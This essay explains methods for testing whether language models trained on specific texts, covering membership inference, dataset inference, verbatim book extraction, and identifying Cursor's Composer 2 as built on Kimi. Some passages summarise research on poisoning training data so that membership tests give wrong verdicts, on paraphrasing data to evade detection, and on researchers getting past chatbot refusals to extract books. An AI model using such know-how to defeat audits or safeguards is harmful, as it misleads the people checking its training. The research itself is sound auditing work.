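The simplest test flags a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. This mostly finds text that is easy to predict, so researchers have looked for scores that adjust for how predictable the text is.

One of them, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the least likely tokens, perhaps the worst 20%. Suppose a model has never seen a certain ten-token sentence. It gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the eight tokens that form stock phrases and 0.01 to each of the two that make up an unusual surname, so the average loss is 1.01. In a second sentence, which was in the training data, it gives every token 0.3, for a loss of 1.20. A loss threshold of 1.1 would label the first sentence as training data and the second as unseen. Min-K% ignores the stock phrases, so it scores the first sentence at 4.61 and the second at 1.20.

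Other tests compare the loss with another measure of the same text, such as its size after ordinary file compression. A tester can also change a few words and check whether the loss rises, on the theory that a model has a lower loss on the exact wording it trained on than on close variants.

The most thorough approach is to train some models with the text and some without it, then record each model's loss on the text. Suppose the loss averages 2.40 in the models trained with it and 2.50 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. If the suspect model's loss is 2.35, that loss is about 2.7 times as likely among models trained with the text as among the others, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Hayes and colleagues trained thousands of small models to do this properly. An outsider usually uses one public model that was probably not trained on the text, called a reference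 model, and compares its loss with the suspect model's. But the two losses may also differ because one model is better at, say, legal prose.

Maini, Jia and colleagues tried all of these in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) on the Pythia models, whose developers published both the training data and a matching set of texts held back from training. The data come in 20 collections, including patents, film subtitles and books. The table gives each test's lowest and highest AUC across the 20.

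| Test | What it compares | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Loss on the text with a threshold | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Min-K% | Loss on the least likely 10% of tokens with a threshold | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Compression | Loss with the compressed size of the text | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Altered copies | Loss on the text with loss on a changed version | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Reference model | Loss in the suspect model with loss in another | 0.42 | 0.57 |

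The test with altered copies got its 0.70 on philosophy papers and its 0.32 on medical abstracts. At 0.32, a test ranks unused texts above used ones about two-thirds of the time. A tester who doesn't know in advance which scoring method suits her kind of text could easily choose one that tends to rank unused texts higher.

### Tests that need only the model's answers

All of these need the probability of every token in a submitted text, which many APIs don't provide. Ertan and colleagues mention one alternative, DE-COP, a multiple-choice quiz that Duarte and colleagues published in 2024. The tester takes a passage from the book, has another language model paraphrase it three times, and asks the suspect model which of the four versions is the original.

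A model that guesses on a four-option quiz will be right 25% of the time. If it is right on 400 of 1,000 passages, chance is not a plausible explanation. But the model may be good at telling a novelist's prose from a machine's paraphrase, and could then do just as well on a book it has never seen. The tester therefore has to run the same quiz on books the developer certainly didn't use, and subtract that score from the first.

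Another method, the N-gram coverage attack, gives the model the opening of a text and collects many continuations. It then measures how many of the short word sequences in the rest of the original text appear in at least one of them. This detects partial memory of a text that the model would never recite in full. Again, the result means little without a comparison, since a continuation of any courtroom scene is likely to contain "may it please the court".

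### The unknown false positive rate

The tester has to choose a threshold for whichever score she uses and say how often it would lead her to wrongly accuse a developer. Since she can't retrain the model without the text, she usually runs the test on other texts that the developer can't have used and counts how many it flags.

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can put an upper limit on the false positive rate for unmarked data, and they illustrate the problem with a deliberately artificial example. Suppose that, without training on the disputed article, a model's loss on it would be 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other unused article is always 1. A tester who treats a loss below 0.5 as evidence of use would find no errors on a thousand other unused articles and report a false positive rate of zero, but the real rate for the disputed article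 is one half.

Her thousand articles show how often this model gives misleading results for other texts. She needs to know how often models from other training runs would give misleading results for the disputed article, but she has only one run to examine. If she had picked that article at random from the full set of 1,001, she could have ranked it among the others, as with a planted string, and it would have stood out misleadingly only by chance. Nobody picked the novelist's book at random, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to it.

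Real losses don't jump between 0 and 1 like this, and I expect few texts to be so peculiar for no reason.

 More ordinary differences between the disputed text and the comparison texts do most of the damage in practice.

### Why later articles are a poor comparison

Anything published after the developer finished collecting data is an obvious source of unused texts, but its subjects may differ from those of earlier texts. Researchers call such a difference between two sets of texts a distribution shift. For example, if a newspaper compares its 2016 articles with its 2023 articles, one about the Chinese balloon that crossed North America in early 2023 is harder for an older model to predict than one about the 2016 election, whether or not the developer used either article.

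Maini and colleagues tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a popular dataset for evaluating membership tests that contrasts Wikipedia articles from before 2023 with later ones. Min-K% reached an AUC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA, but only about 0.5 on training and held-back Wikipedia articles from the same period. The researchers then repeated the original comparison, replacing the older articles with Wikipedia text that Pythia's developers had held back. The model had trained on none of these texts, yet Min-K% still labelled the older ones as training data, with an AUC of 0.7, because it was detecting the articles' age.

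In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr ran "blind" tests, which use only the texts and never the model, on eight published evaluation datasets. These tests separated training texts from the others better than the best published attacks did. Since a blind test doesn't use the model, its success comes entirely from differences between the two sets of texts. If an attack does worse than a blind test on the same data, its results are no evidence that it detects training.

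A tester can run a blind test based on word counts to check whether two sets of texts are well matched. Ertan and colleagues did this on five collections and got AUCs between 0.498 and 0.528, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so their sets were well matched. An expert witness who skips this check risks being challenged, because the other side can run it in an afternoon.

### Closer matches

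One way to answer the objection is to choose better comparison texts. In a study separate from their work on copyright traps, Meeus and colleagues compared scientific preprints from the month before a model's developer stopped collecting training data with preprints from the month after. Simple classifiers couldn't tell the two groups apart.

Zhang and colleagues accept that this reduces the shift but see several problems with it:

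- It works only for text published just before the cutoff, so it is no help to the novelist with the 1997 book.
- The cutoff is the date of the latest data. A developer with a cutoff of April 2023 may have copied a newspaper's website in 2022, in which case none of the articles from March 2023 are in the data and the test will find nothing.
- Recent texts have had little time to spread to other websites, so they are the ones that a model is least likely to have memorised.
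- Developers may add data after the official cutoff, and OpenAI has acknowledged doing so. Some of the supposedly unused texts may then be in the training data.

The first three limit what the test can find. The last can make a test with a well-chosen threshold less sensitive, but it can also leave the tester with no text she can safely assume was not used in training.

### Unpublished drafts and Harry Potter

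Maini and colleagues suggest that an author compare the published version of a book with drafts she kept to herself. The drafts are by the same person on the same subject, but the developer can't have trained on them.

They are also drafts, and a final version is usually more polished and complete, so a model may predict it better without having been trained on it. Zhang and colleagues consider it a much more serious problem that publication changes the rest of the web.

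Their Harry Potter example, in which a model learns the hero's name from other people's writing about the books, works even if J. K. Rowling picked that name at random and was equally likely to publish a book about Leo Osborne. (According to British statistics, Leo and Osborne are as common as Harry and Potter.)

A fair comparison would need a model from a world in which Rowling had published the other version. Someone would have to replace Harry with Leo in every review and fan page, undo the book's influence on popular culture, including baby names, and then retrain the model.

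A positive result is easier to interpret for an obscure article that nobody ever quoted. But other people have copied and discussed most of the texts that leave a detectable trace, and this repetition makes a test more sensitive while making a positive result harder to interpret.

### Pooling many weak scores

Dataset inference, the other main reply, starts from the fact that a score which is nearly useless for one paragraph may be useful for a thousand. Maini and colleagues proceed as follows:

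1. The author supplies passages from her published work and comparable passages that she has kept private. The tester splits each group into two parts.
2. On the first part of each group, the tester computes 52 different scores for every passage, mostly variants of the tests in the table above.
3. A linear regression finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates published passages from private ones.
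4. The tester applies this combination to the second part of each group and uses a t-test to check whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

The split is essential because some combination of the 52 scores will separate almost any two groups by luck. The final test therefore has to use passages that played no part in choosing the combination.

For two groups of n passages each, the t-statistic is

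t = (difference between the average scores) / (s × √(2/n))

where s is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose training shifts the average by a tenth of a standard deviation. For a single passage this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing. With 100 passages in each group, t is 0.7 and the p-value is 0.24. With 1,000, t is 2.2 and the p-value is 0.013. With 10,000, the p-value is below one in a trillion.

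On the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, the method detected all 20 collections using 1,000 passages from each. The p-value was 0.01 for one collection and below 0.001 for the other 19. For more than half of the collections, about 100 passages were enough. Detection was easier in larger models and in models whose developers had not removed duplicates from the data.

Maini and colleagues also looked for false alarms. They split the held-back texts of each collection into two halves and tested one against the other. The lowest of the 20 p-values was 0.58, so the method raised none. This is encouraging, but less so than it looks:

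- No errors in 20 trials is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 14%.
- The researchers tried six ways of cleaning the scores, and three of them did produce false alarms, four in all, two on a collection of books and two on patents. They then recommended one of the versions without any. A method chosen in this way may do worse on new data.
- Both halves came from the same held-back set, so there was no difference between them for the test to mistake for training. An author who compares her published chapters with her drafts has no such assurance.

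The last problem is the most important, because pooling reduces the effect of chance but does not reduce a systematic difference. If finished chapters are a tenth of a standard deviation easier to predict than drafts, the arithmetic above gives the same p-values for a developer who never trained on the book. With 10,000 passages, the author would wrongly accuse that developer with a p-value below one in a trillion.

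The method's formula for combining p-values does make it cautious in another way. The researchers repeat the procedure with ten different splits and combine the results as

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

A typical model that was not trained on the texts would produce ten p-values of 0.5, which combine to 0.999. Combining them protects developers against bad luck in a single split, but not against mismatched texts.

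Dataset inference did less well in the comparison with STAMP, where it failed to detect two of the four benchmarks at the 5% threshold. The method also needs the model's loss on every passage. Maini and colleagues envisage a neutral third party, such as a law enforcement agency, getting these losses from the developer and running the test.

### Data used for fine-tuning

These tests work far better on fine-tuning data. Ertan and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on five collections for three passes each. Before this extra training, their tests detected about 1% of the texts at a false positive rate of 1%, which is no better than chance. Afterwards, the loss test alone detected at least 98.8% of the texts in every collection.

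Detection rates depend heavily on how the developer fine-tunes the model. LoRA, a very common method that takes less computation, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With LoRA, the loss test detected only 2% to 4% of the texts, and the reference-model test, which did best, detected 12% to 20%.

A newer method needs only the model's answers. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, consider an online clinic, HealthCareMagic, that owns a large set of real conversations between patients and doctors. A company fine-tunes a model on 7,000 of these conversations, perhaps paraphrased, and claims it used only conversations written by ChatGPT.

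The reference-model test identified the wrong dataset here. A lower score is supposed to indicate training data. After the company paraphrased the clinic's conversations, they scored 0.411 on average, while the ChatGPT conversations, which the company had not used, scored 0.115. ChatGPT's prose is easier to predict than what real patients and doctors write.

The new method compares the model's general way of writing with the clinic's data, rather than testing individual records. The tester first collects the model's answers to blank questions. She avoids the clinic's own questions because they could make a model that was never trained on the clinic's data sound like the clinic. A program then turns some of the answers into slightly different questions, and the tester repeats the process until she has a large and varied sample. She scores the sample from 0 to 1 on how closely it matches the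 clinic's data in vocabulary and meaning.

Some of the clinic's characteristic words, such as "query", "consult" and "ChatDoctor", were still prominent in the model's answers after paraphrasing. They also remained after distillation, in which the company used the ChatGPT conversations to train a second model on the first one's knowledge. Unlike most datasets, the benchmark dataset that includes these conversations contains its own name, "ChatDoctor". Finding that name in a model's answers is a little like finding "BusyBox v" in a binary.

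To check the score, the researchers compared datasets directly. Against the original, a different batch of the clinic's conversations scored 0.990, a paraphrased version scored 0.966, and the ChatGPT conversations scored 0.587. The researchers propose 0.6 as the dividing line, only 0.013 above the ChatGPT score. Another online clinic's conversations would probably resemble HealthCareMagic's more than ChatGPT's do, and could well score above 0.6.

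The tester concludes that the data were used if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the score is above the threshold. This interval accounts for random variation in which answers the tester collected, but not for the chance that an innocent company's data resemble the clinic's. A result at "95% confidence" therefore doesn't limit the false positive rate in the sense that Zhang and colleagues require.

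### Training on a paraphrase

A developer who expects a test can have another model rewrite the texts before training on them. Ertan and colleagues tried this in January 2026 with a program that rewrites the prose but leaves headings, citations and code unchanged. It generates three versions of each section and keeps the one that best preserves the meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original. A stronger version also deletes names, numbers and dates, and merges the text into a single block.

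They then tested the fine-tuned models using the original texts, as an author would have to. The table gives the share of training texts detected at a false positive rate of 1%, with the range across the five collections.

| Model and test | Trained on the originals | Trained on paraphrases | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, average of eight tests | 0.95 | 0.18–0.43 | 0.04–0.15 |
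| Llama-3.2-3B, reference model only | 1.00 | 0.75–0.97 | 0.18–0.60 |
| Pythia-6.9B, average of eight tests | 0.95 | 0.13–0.39 | 0.02–0.10 |
| Pythia-6.9B, reference model only | 1.00 | 0.36–0.92 | 0.06–0.36 |

The averages make paraphrasing look more effective at hiding texts than it would be against a real tester, who would use the best test available. On Llama, the reference-model test still caught at least three-quarters of the texts after ordinary paraphrasing, and it took stronger paraphrasing to bring that share down.

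All these results came after three full passes over the data, the most favourable conditions for detection. With LoRA, the average was only 0.04 to 0.06 before paraphrasing and 0.02 or 0.03 after.

Ertan and colleagues conclude that a developer loses nothing by paraphrasing its training texts, but I doubt that their test would reveal a moderate loss. They had three language models grade answers to 325 questions about the material. The average score was 47.8 before LoRA fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the originals and 52.8 after training on the paraphrases. Training on the originals raised the score by less than two points, so the questions can't have depended much on the texts.

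Paraphrasing also costs money. The program writes three versions of every section, which is cheap for a few thousand books but very expensive for trillions of tokens. A developer worried about a lawsuit would presumably paraphrase only the risky part of its data. It would need to paraphrase that part thoroughly, because a defence that rewrote only the most influential examples left average detection at about 0.85.

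### Planting text to change the verdict

Outsiders can interfere with these tests too, since anyone can edit Wikipedia or post on Reddit and so add text to a future training set. Security researchers call this data poisoning. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make tests both flag text that wasn't in the training set and miss text that was. In one imagined case, a disgruntled author wants to sue a developer that carefully excluded her novels. She publishes altered text that doesn't count as a copy of her books but makes a model trained on it behave as if it had been trained on the novels.

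To make such a text, a program starts with a close copy of the target. It then replaces one token at a time, choosing replacements that keep the model's internal response as similar as possible, until the text no longer meets the agreed definition of a copy. To hide a text that the developer did use, the program starts with an unrelated text and changes it until it barely qualifies as a copy.

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B on about 100,000 texts, some of them planted. They planted one text for each item they wanted to hide and ten for each unused item they wanted to make look used. In one set of experiments, two texts counted as copies if they shared seven consecutive tokens. The AUC fell from 0.587 to 0.252 for the loss test and from 0.647 to 0.089 for the reference-model test. The reference-model test therefore ranked unused texts above used ones 91% of the time.

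Dataset inference failed in the same way. Without poisoning, it gave a p-value of 0.007 for the used texts and 0.952 for the unused ones. With poisoning, the values were 0.999 and less than 0.001, so pooling a thousand misleading scores gave a highly significant but wrong result.

The reference-model test was the best of the five before poisoning and the worst after it. Mangaokar and colleagues prove that if an attacker can find texts that imitate the effect of a copy closely enough, the better a test works on clean data, the worse it does on poisoned data.

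How alarming this is depends partly on what counts as a copy. A text that matches a novel except for one changed word in every seven shares no run of seven words with it, but most judges would call it a copy and would not regard the test's answer as a false positive. Other definitions were harder to exploit, but when copies were defined by similarity of meaning, poisoning still cut the AUC of the reference-model test from 0.632 to 0.281, well below chance.

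The experiments also gave the attacker a lot of influence. Ten planted texts for each of up to 500 unused items would make up nearly 5% of the fine-tuning data, and the researchers didn't test the main phase of training because of the cost. A single author could hardly supply that share of a commercial developer's data. But she could publish many altered copies of one novel, and a developer accused through a membership test can now ask whether she did. A manufacturer accused of shipping BusyBox has no such defence, because nobody can put an error message into its firmware by posting it online.

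### Following up a lead

A membership score can still help an investigator decide where to look. Suppose a publisher has 10,000 articles, a developer used 1,000 of them for fine-tuning, and a test detects 15% of these at a false positive rate of 1%, roughly what the reference-model test achieved with LoRA. The test flags 150 used articles and 90 unused ones, so about 62% of the flagged articles were used, compared with 10% of the whole archive. If the false positive rate is really 3%, the share falls to 36%. The flagged list is still a much better place to start than the full archive, but an expert who told a court that the rate was 1% would have understated it by a factor of three.

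These tests are barely more accurate than guessing for the main phase of training, so a publisher would do better to start with the articles that other websites have copied most.

Engineers enforcing the GPL used network fingerprints in much the same way, to guess what software a device was running before they opened it. They could measure how reliable a fingerprint was by scanning devices whose software they already knew. Nobody outside the companies has a set of commercial models with known training data for a similar test. When a fingerprint suggested Linux, the engineers could check by unpacking the firmware and reading the strings in it. To confirm a promising score, a tester has to get the model to produce the text itself or get the developer to hand over its records.

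## Getting the model to reproduce the text

The most direct way to confirm a promising score is to give the model the opening of the work, ask it to continue, and see whether it writes out the rest. Researchers call this verbatim extraction. It needs only the text that every API returns. Zhang and colleagues reject membership inference as proof but accept verbatim extraction, planted strings and watermarks. However, extraction succeeds with far fewer works than a publisher would like, and testers sometimes count matches that any good model could have produced without training on the work.

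### Measuring the match

Early tests scored the overlap loosely. In *Measuring Copyright Risks of Large Language Model via Partial Information Probing* (2024), Zhao, Shao and colleagues cut novels, news articles and song lyrics into short samples. For example, they took 50-word samples from *The Hobbit*, gave a model the first 20 words of each and compared its continuation with the other 30. Their score, ROUGE-L, counts the words that two texts have in the same order, even if other words come in between.

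The sentence "She ran to the edge of the wood and waited" contains, in order, five of the twelve words in "He walked slowly to the door of the old house and knocked" (to, the, of, the, and). That gives a score of 0.42, although the longest run of words the two sentences share is two. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.33 on the novels, but without scores for novels it could not have seen, we can't tell how much of that was recall.

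The longest run of consecutive matching words is a much better measure, but it is slightly too strict for a whole book, because a single "Mom" in place of "Mum" breaks the run. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore join nearby runs. They first join exact runs that are at most two words apart and discard anything shorter than 20 words. Then they join the remaining pieces across gaps of up to ten words and keep only passages with at least 100 matching words, not counting the words in the gaps.

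### Why a long match is not luck

The probability that a model writes a particular passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. The table shows it for passages whose tokens all have the same probability. Fifty tokens are about 38 words.

| Probability of each token | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
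|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.3 | 0.000006 | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵³ |

The first row roughly describes a legal notice, where each word almost determines the next. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) investigated which row describes ordinary prose, using Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Because they had the weights, they could calculate the probability that the model would produce any given passage without waiting for it to do so.

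One test book was *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel that came out after Meta had finished training the model. They took about 62,000 overlapping passages and calculated how likely the model was to continue each one with the exact next 50 tokens. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no probability reached 10⁻¹⁵, so a tester who tried each of the remaining passages 1,000 times would have at most about one chance in 16 million of any accidental match.

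Zhang and colleagues give a more formal version, which treats extraction as the same kind of ranking test as a planted string. The owner of a planted number knows exactly how many other numbers she could have drawn. For ordinary text, the alternatives are all the plausible continuations of the prompt. If these were equally likely in advance, then

false positive rate ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations)

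Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence that a model was trained on a particular text, because there is only one plausible continuation. A news report could continue in many ways after its first half. With just two equally plausible words at each of 50 places, there would be about 10¹⁵ continuations, and a tester who tried 1,000 prompts would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of a false positive.

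But plausible continuations are not equally likely, and nobody can list them, so an expert could not defend the formula's result under cross-examination. The formula still shows why testers should use short prompts and long, unpredictable passages.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, replace the imaginary list with real comparison passages that the model cannot have trained on. The tester runs the same procedure on N of them and calculates

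p = (1 + number of comparison passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

The p-value is reliable only to the extent that the comparison passages resemble the disputed text, and poor resemblance ruined many membership tests. This matters much less for extraction, because the differences in probability are so much larger. A model that writes a 50-token passage once in 1,000 attempts gives it a probability at least a trillion times higher than it gave any ordinary passage of *Great Big Beautiful Life*. A difference in subject or date is very unlikely to explain that.

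Short matches are weaker evidence, because a model can sometimes predict a few words of a passage it was not trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages. It correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had not. So ordinary prediction accounts for roughly a quarter of the matches on the trained passages.

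They also calculated how probable a 50-token passage from a book must be under Llama 3.1 70B before ordinary prediction stops being a good explanation. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A passage can therefore be far above the threshold and still be so improbable that no tester would ever see the model write it. A tester could find such passages through an API that gives probabilities for submitted text, but not through one that returns only answers.

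### Matches that prove nothing

Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce the copyright notice of *Great Big Beautiful Life* without having seen the novel, since publishers print nearly the same notice in every book. Famous quotations can mislead in the same way. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Phi-4, a model whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It reproduced text from four places in the book, including two passages that Coates quotes, one from the King James Bible and one from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

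A tester should search for each matching passage elsewhere and discard those that other people have published, just as a software expert discards standard library code before comparing two programs. A novel's best-known lines are weak evidence because the model may have learned them from quotations. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google all reproduced the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain lines that many websites quote. An ordinary paragraph that people rarely quote would be better evidence.

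Text that the tester puts in the prompt doesn't count as evidence of training either. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked a chatbot version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 others, it repeated both sets equally well.

The prompt can also supply the answer less obviously. Some researchers used a computer search to find odd-looking prompts that made a model produce a chosen sentence, and they counted a success if the prompt was shorter than the sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues repeated this successfully on Llama 2 with Wayne Gretzky's famous line about the shots you don't take. It worked just as well with something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. The search had tuned the prompt to the sentence, so the prompt itself contained the information.

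Lemley and Cooper point out that Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet*, but only if someone types it in. A tester may still prompt a model with the first sentence of a book, provided she counts only the text that follows and has not tuned the prompt to produce it.

### What researchers have recovered

In the largest study of individual books, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that Meta, among others, used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the book's next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

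Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. Passages that the model had at least a 50% chance of reproducing covered 43% of the text, and those with at least a 1% chance covered 91%. Researchers then prompted the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue with the most probable text it could find, adding only the chapter headings. It produced almost the entire 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1 against the original.

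This was an extreme case. For most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text was extractable from that model, and it had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. Models of similar size also differed a good deal. About 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 4% from a DeepSeek model and 6% from an Alibaba model.

Closed models are harder to test because they behave as chatbots and may refuse to recite books. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of them on 13 books in August and September 2025. They supplied only a short opening, usually a sentence or two, and then kept asking the model to continue, so the model produced everything after that. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start, but the researchers first had to get past the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

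The table shows what share of the first Harry Potter book they recovered, and the length in words of the longest nearly word-for-word passage from each of four books.

| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* | *Harry Potter* | *Frankenstein* | *The Hobbit* | *A Game of Thrones* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 8,732 | 8,835 | 1,091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 448 | 571 | 138 |
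| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 275 | 1,816 | 836 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 474 | 205 | 0 |

Researchers recovered more than 94% of each of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, namely *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are out of copyright in the United States. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, and no model got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a novel by Courtney Milan. GPT-4.1 scored zero for *A Game of Thrones*, which is a useful check on the scoring because the model wrote scenes with the right characters and similar events, but never 100 matching words.

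If a model reproduces a passage of several thousand words, there is no reasonable doubt that the text was in its training data. The percentages are less informative, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had already memorised, so the results are weak evidence about an average book. They also used different settings for each model and reported each model's best run, so the table can't be used to rank the models. All four models have since been superseded, and a claimant would have to repeat the test on the model she is suing over.

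### Running the test on a closed model

To rule out retrieval, the tester should use the API with every tool switched off, because the consumer app may search the web without showing it. She should also start each attempt in a new conversation. She can check for retrieval by asking the model to continue an article published that morning. If it does so word for word, something is retrieving web pages.

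She also needs comparison works that cannot have been in the training data. Later books in the same series are good candidates because they share an author, a style and often characters with the disputed work. Ahmed and colleagues used a single comparison work, *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel from July 2025, and no model could continue it. One book can't support a low error rate, but their evidence is strong because the passages the models reproduced are long. If she had 99 comparison works and none produced a 100-word match, the formula above would give a p-value of 0.01 for a disputed work that did.

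Next, the tester should record the exact version of the model. The API names for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 in the study included a date, but "gemini-2.5-pro" and "grok-3" did not, so an outsider can't be sure that those names will refer to the same models a few months later. A company can also withdraw a dated version. By 29 November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its own chat app, less than three months after the researchers told the company about their results. A claimant would be wise to have an independent witness run the test while the model is still available.

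The tester should keep every prompt and every answer, including the failures. Ahmed and colleagues set the models to choose words with as little randomness as possible, yet GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later granted an identical one. A single attempt is therefore a poor guide. Repeated attempts, unlike repeated membership tests, barely weaken the statistical evidence, because a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ multiplied by several thousand is still tiny. But an expert who shows the court one successful answer should be able to say how many attempts it took, particularly if she had to get past a refusal.

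### When nothing comes out

Lemley and Cooper note from the record of Richard Kadrey's lawsuit against Meta that his novel *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the book's opening sentences, and the model wrote a different story. It did name the hero, James Stark, who was not in the prompt, but a model could learn his name from reviews. An author in Kadrey's position could run the test correctly and find nothing, even though the developer had used the book.

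Sometimes the test stops too early. If a model writes a passage once in 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who tries 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it. She needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The prompt can matter even more. About 12.5% of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of preceding text, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. With closed models, a refusal can be mistaken for a failure to memorise the text. GPT-4.1 typically stopped at the end of the first chapter, which is better evidence of its safeguards than of what OpenAI trained it on.

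### What a reproduced passage leaves open

A passage the model writes out must have been in its training data in some form, but it may not have come from the copy the claimant has in mind. This is a particular problem for popular books, which are the easiest to extract.

Small differences between editions can help show which copy a model was trained on. The copy of *Harry Potter* in Books3 has British spelling, while Llama 3.1 70B wrote the book with American spelling. Meta is known to have used Books3, so the model most likely also trained on an American edition, or on many quotations from one. A publisher whose paid edition differs from the pirated one could check which version a model reproduces, much as engineers look for copied mistakes.

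The output doesn't show whether the developer bought the book, borrowed it or downloaded it from a pirate site. A passage from one chapter also doesn't prove that the developer had the whole book. Ahmed and colleagues recovered four books almost completely from Claude, and those are the only ones they claim were in the training data in full.

Extracting one book from a model is also no evidence that it memorised another. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues argue that this makes class actions a poor fit for claims about memorisation, since a model may have memorised one author's book and hardly anything by the other members of the class. A publisher with 1,000 titles might extract ten from a model and still have no direct evidence about the other 990.

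### A fixed file and a sampled answer

An engineer who reads all of a router's firmware without finding a certain error message also learns that the message isn't there, because the file is complete and does not change.

A model's weights are fixed, but its answers usually vary. At each step the software normally picks the next token at random, using probabilities set by the weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable text, and Cooper, Lemley and colleagues got the same *Harry Potter* text each time they did this. Someone testing a closed model sees only a sample of its answers, after the company has filtered them.

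Lemley and Cooper ask whether a model that behaves like this contains a "copy" of a book in the legal sense. Courts have readily treated compiled code as a copy of its source code because the compiler translates one into the other predictably, even though the two look nothing alike. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to treat a model that writes out a book in response to a simple prompt the same way. If the book appears only once in thousands of attempts, they think the model probably holds the ingredients of a copy rather than a copy, since nobody would say that it also stored the thousands of other answers.

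They call this conclusion tentative and point out a difficulty with it. The memorised passage might have a probability of one in 1,000, while each of the other answers has one in 100 million, so the passage is clearly not just another possible answer. (Lemley has represented AI developers in copyright cases, including Meta and Anthropic.) A German court and an English court have disagreed about whether models contain copies.

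Someone who only wants to prove that a model was trained on a text can largely ignore the legal dispute over whether the model contains a copy of it. If the model reproduces a distinctive 100-word passage once in 1,000 attempts, that is excellent evidence that the text was in the training data.

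## Showing that a closed model was built from another model

Licences cover models as well as programs. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so another company can download them, train them further and sell access to the result through an API. If that company ignores the licence, it is doing much the same thing as a router maker that ships BusyBox without the source code.

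### A name left in the traffic

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, launched a model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) notes that the launch post did not mention any outside model. A developer known as Fynn found one within hours. As VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* explains, Fynn routed the tool's API traffic through a local program that displayed each request. One request contained the model's internal name:

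accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast

Anysphere makes Cursor, "kimi-k2p5" is evidently Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. "0317" looks like a date, 17 March, which was two days before the launch. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon did so again.

Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then compared Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, with Kimi's. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* reports that he found them identical and concluded that Cursor had almost certainly fine-tuned Moonshot's model. Outsiders can often compare tokenizers through an API that reports how many tokens it charges for. If two models give the same count for hundreds of odd strings, such as misspelt Finnish words, they almost certainly share a tokenizer.

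A shared tokenizer doesn't prove shared weights, because Moonshot publishes its tokenizer and a developer could use it in a model trained from scratch. A mismatch would have been more informative, because a model built on Kimi would normally keep Kimi's tokenizer. Replacing the tokenizer of a finished model takes a lot of retraining.

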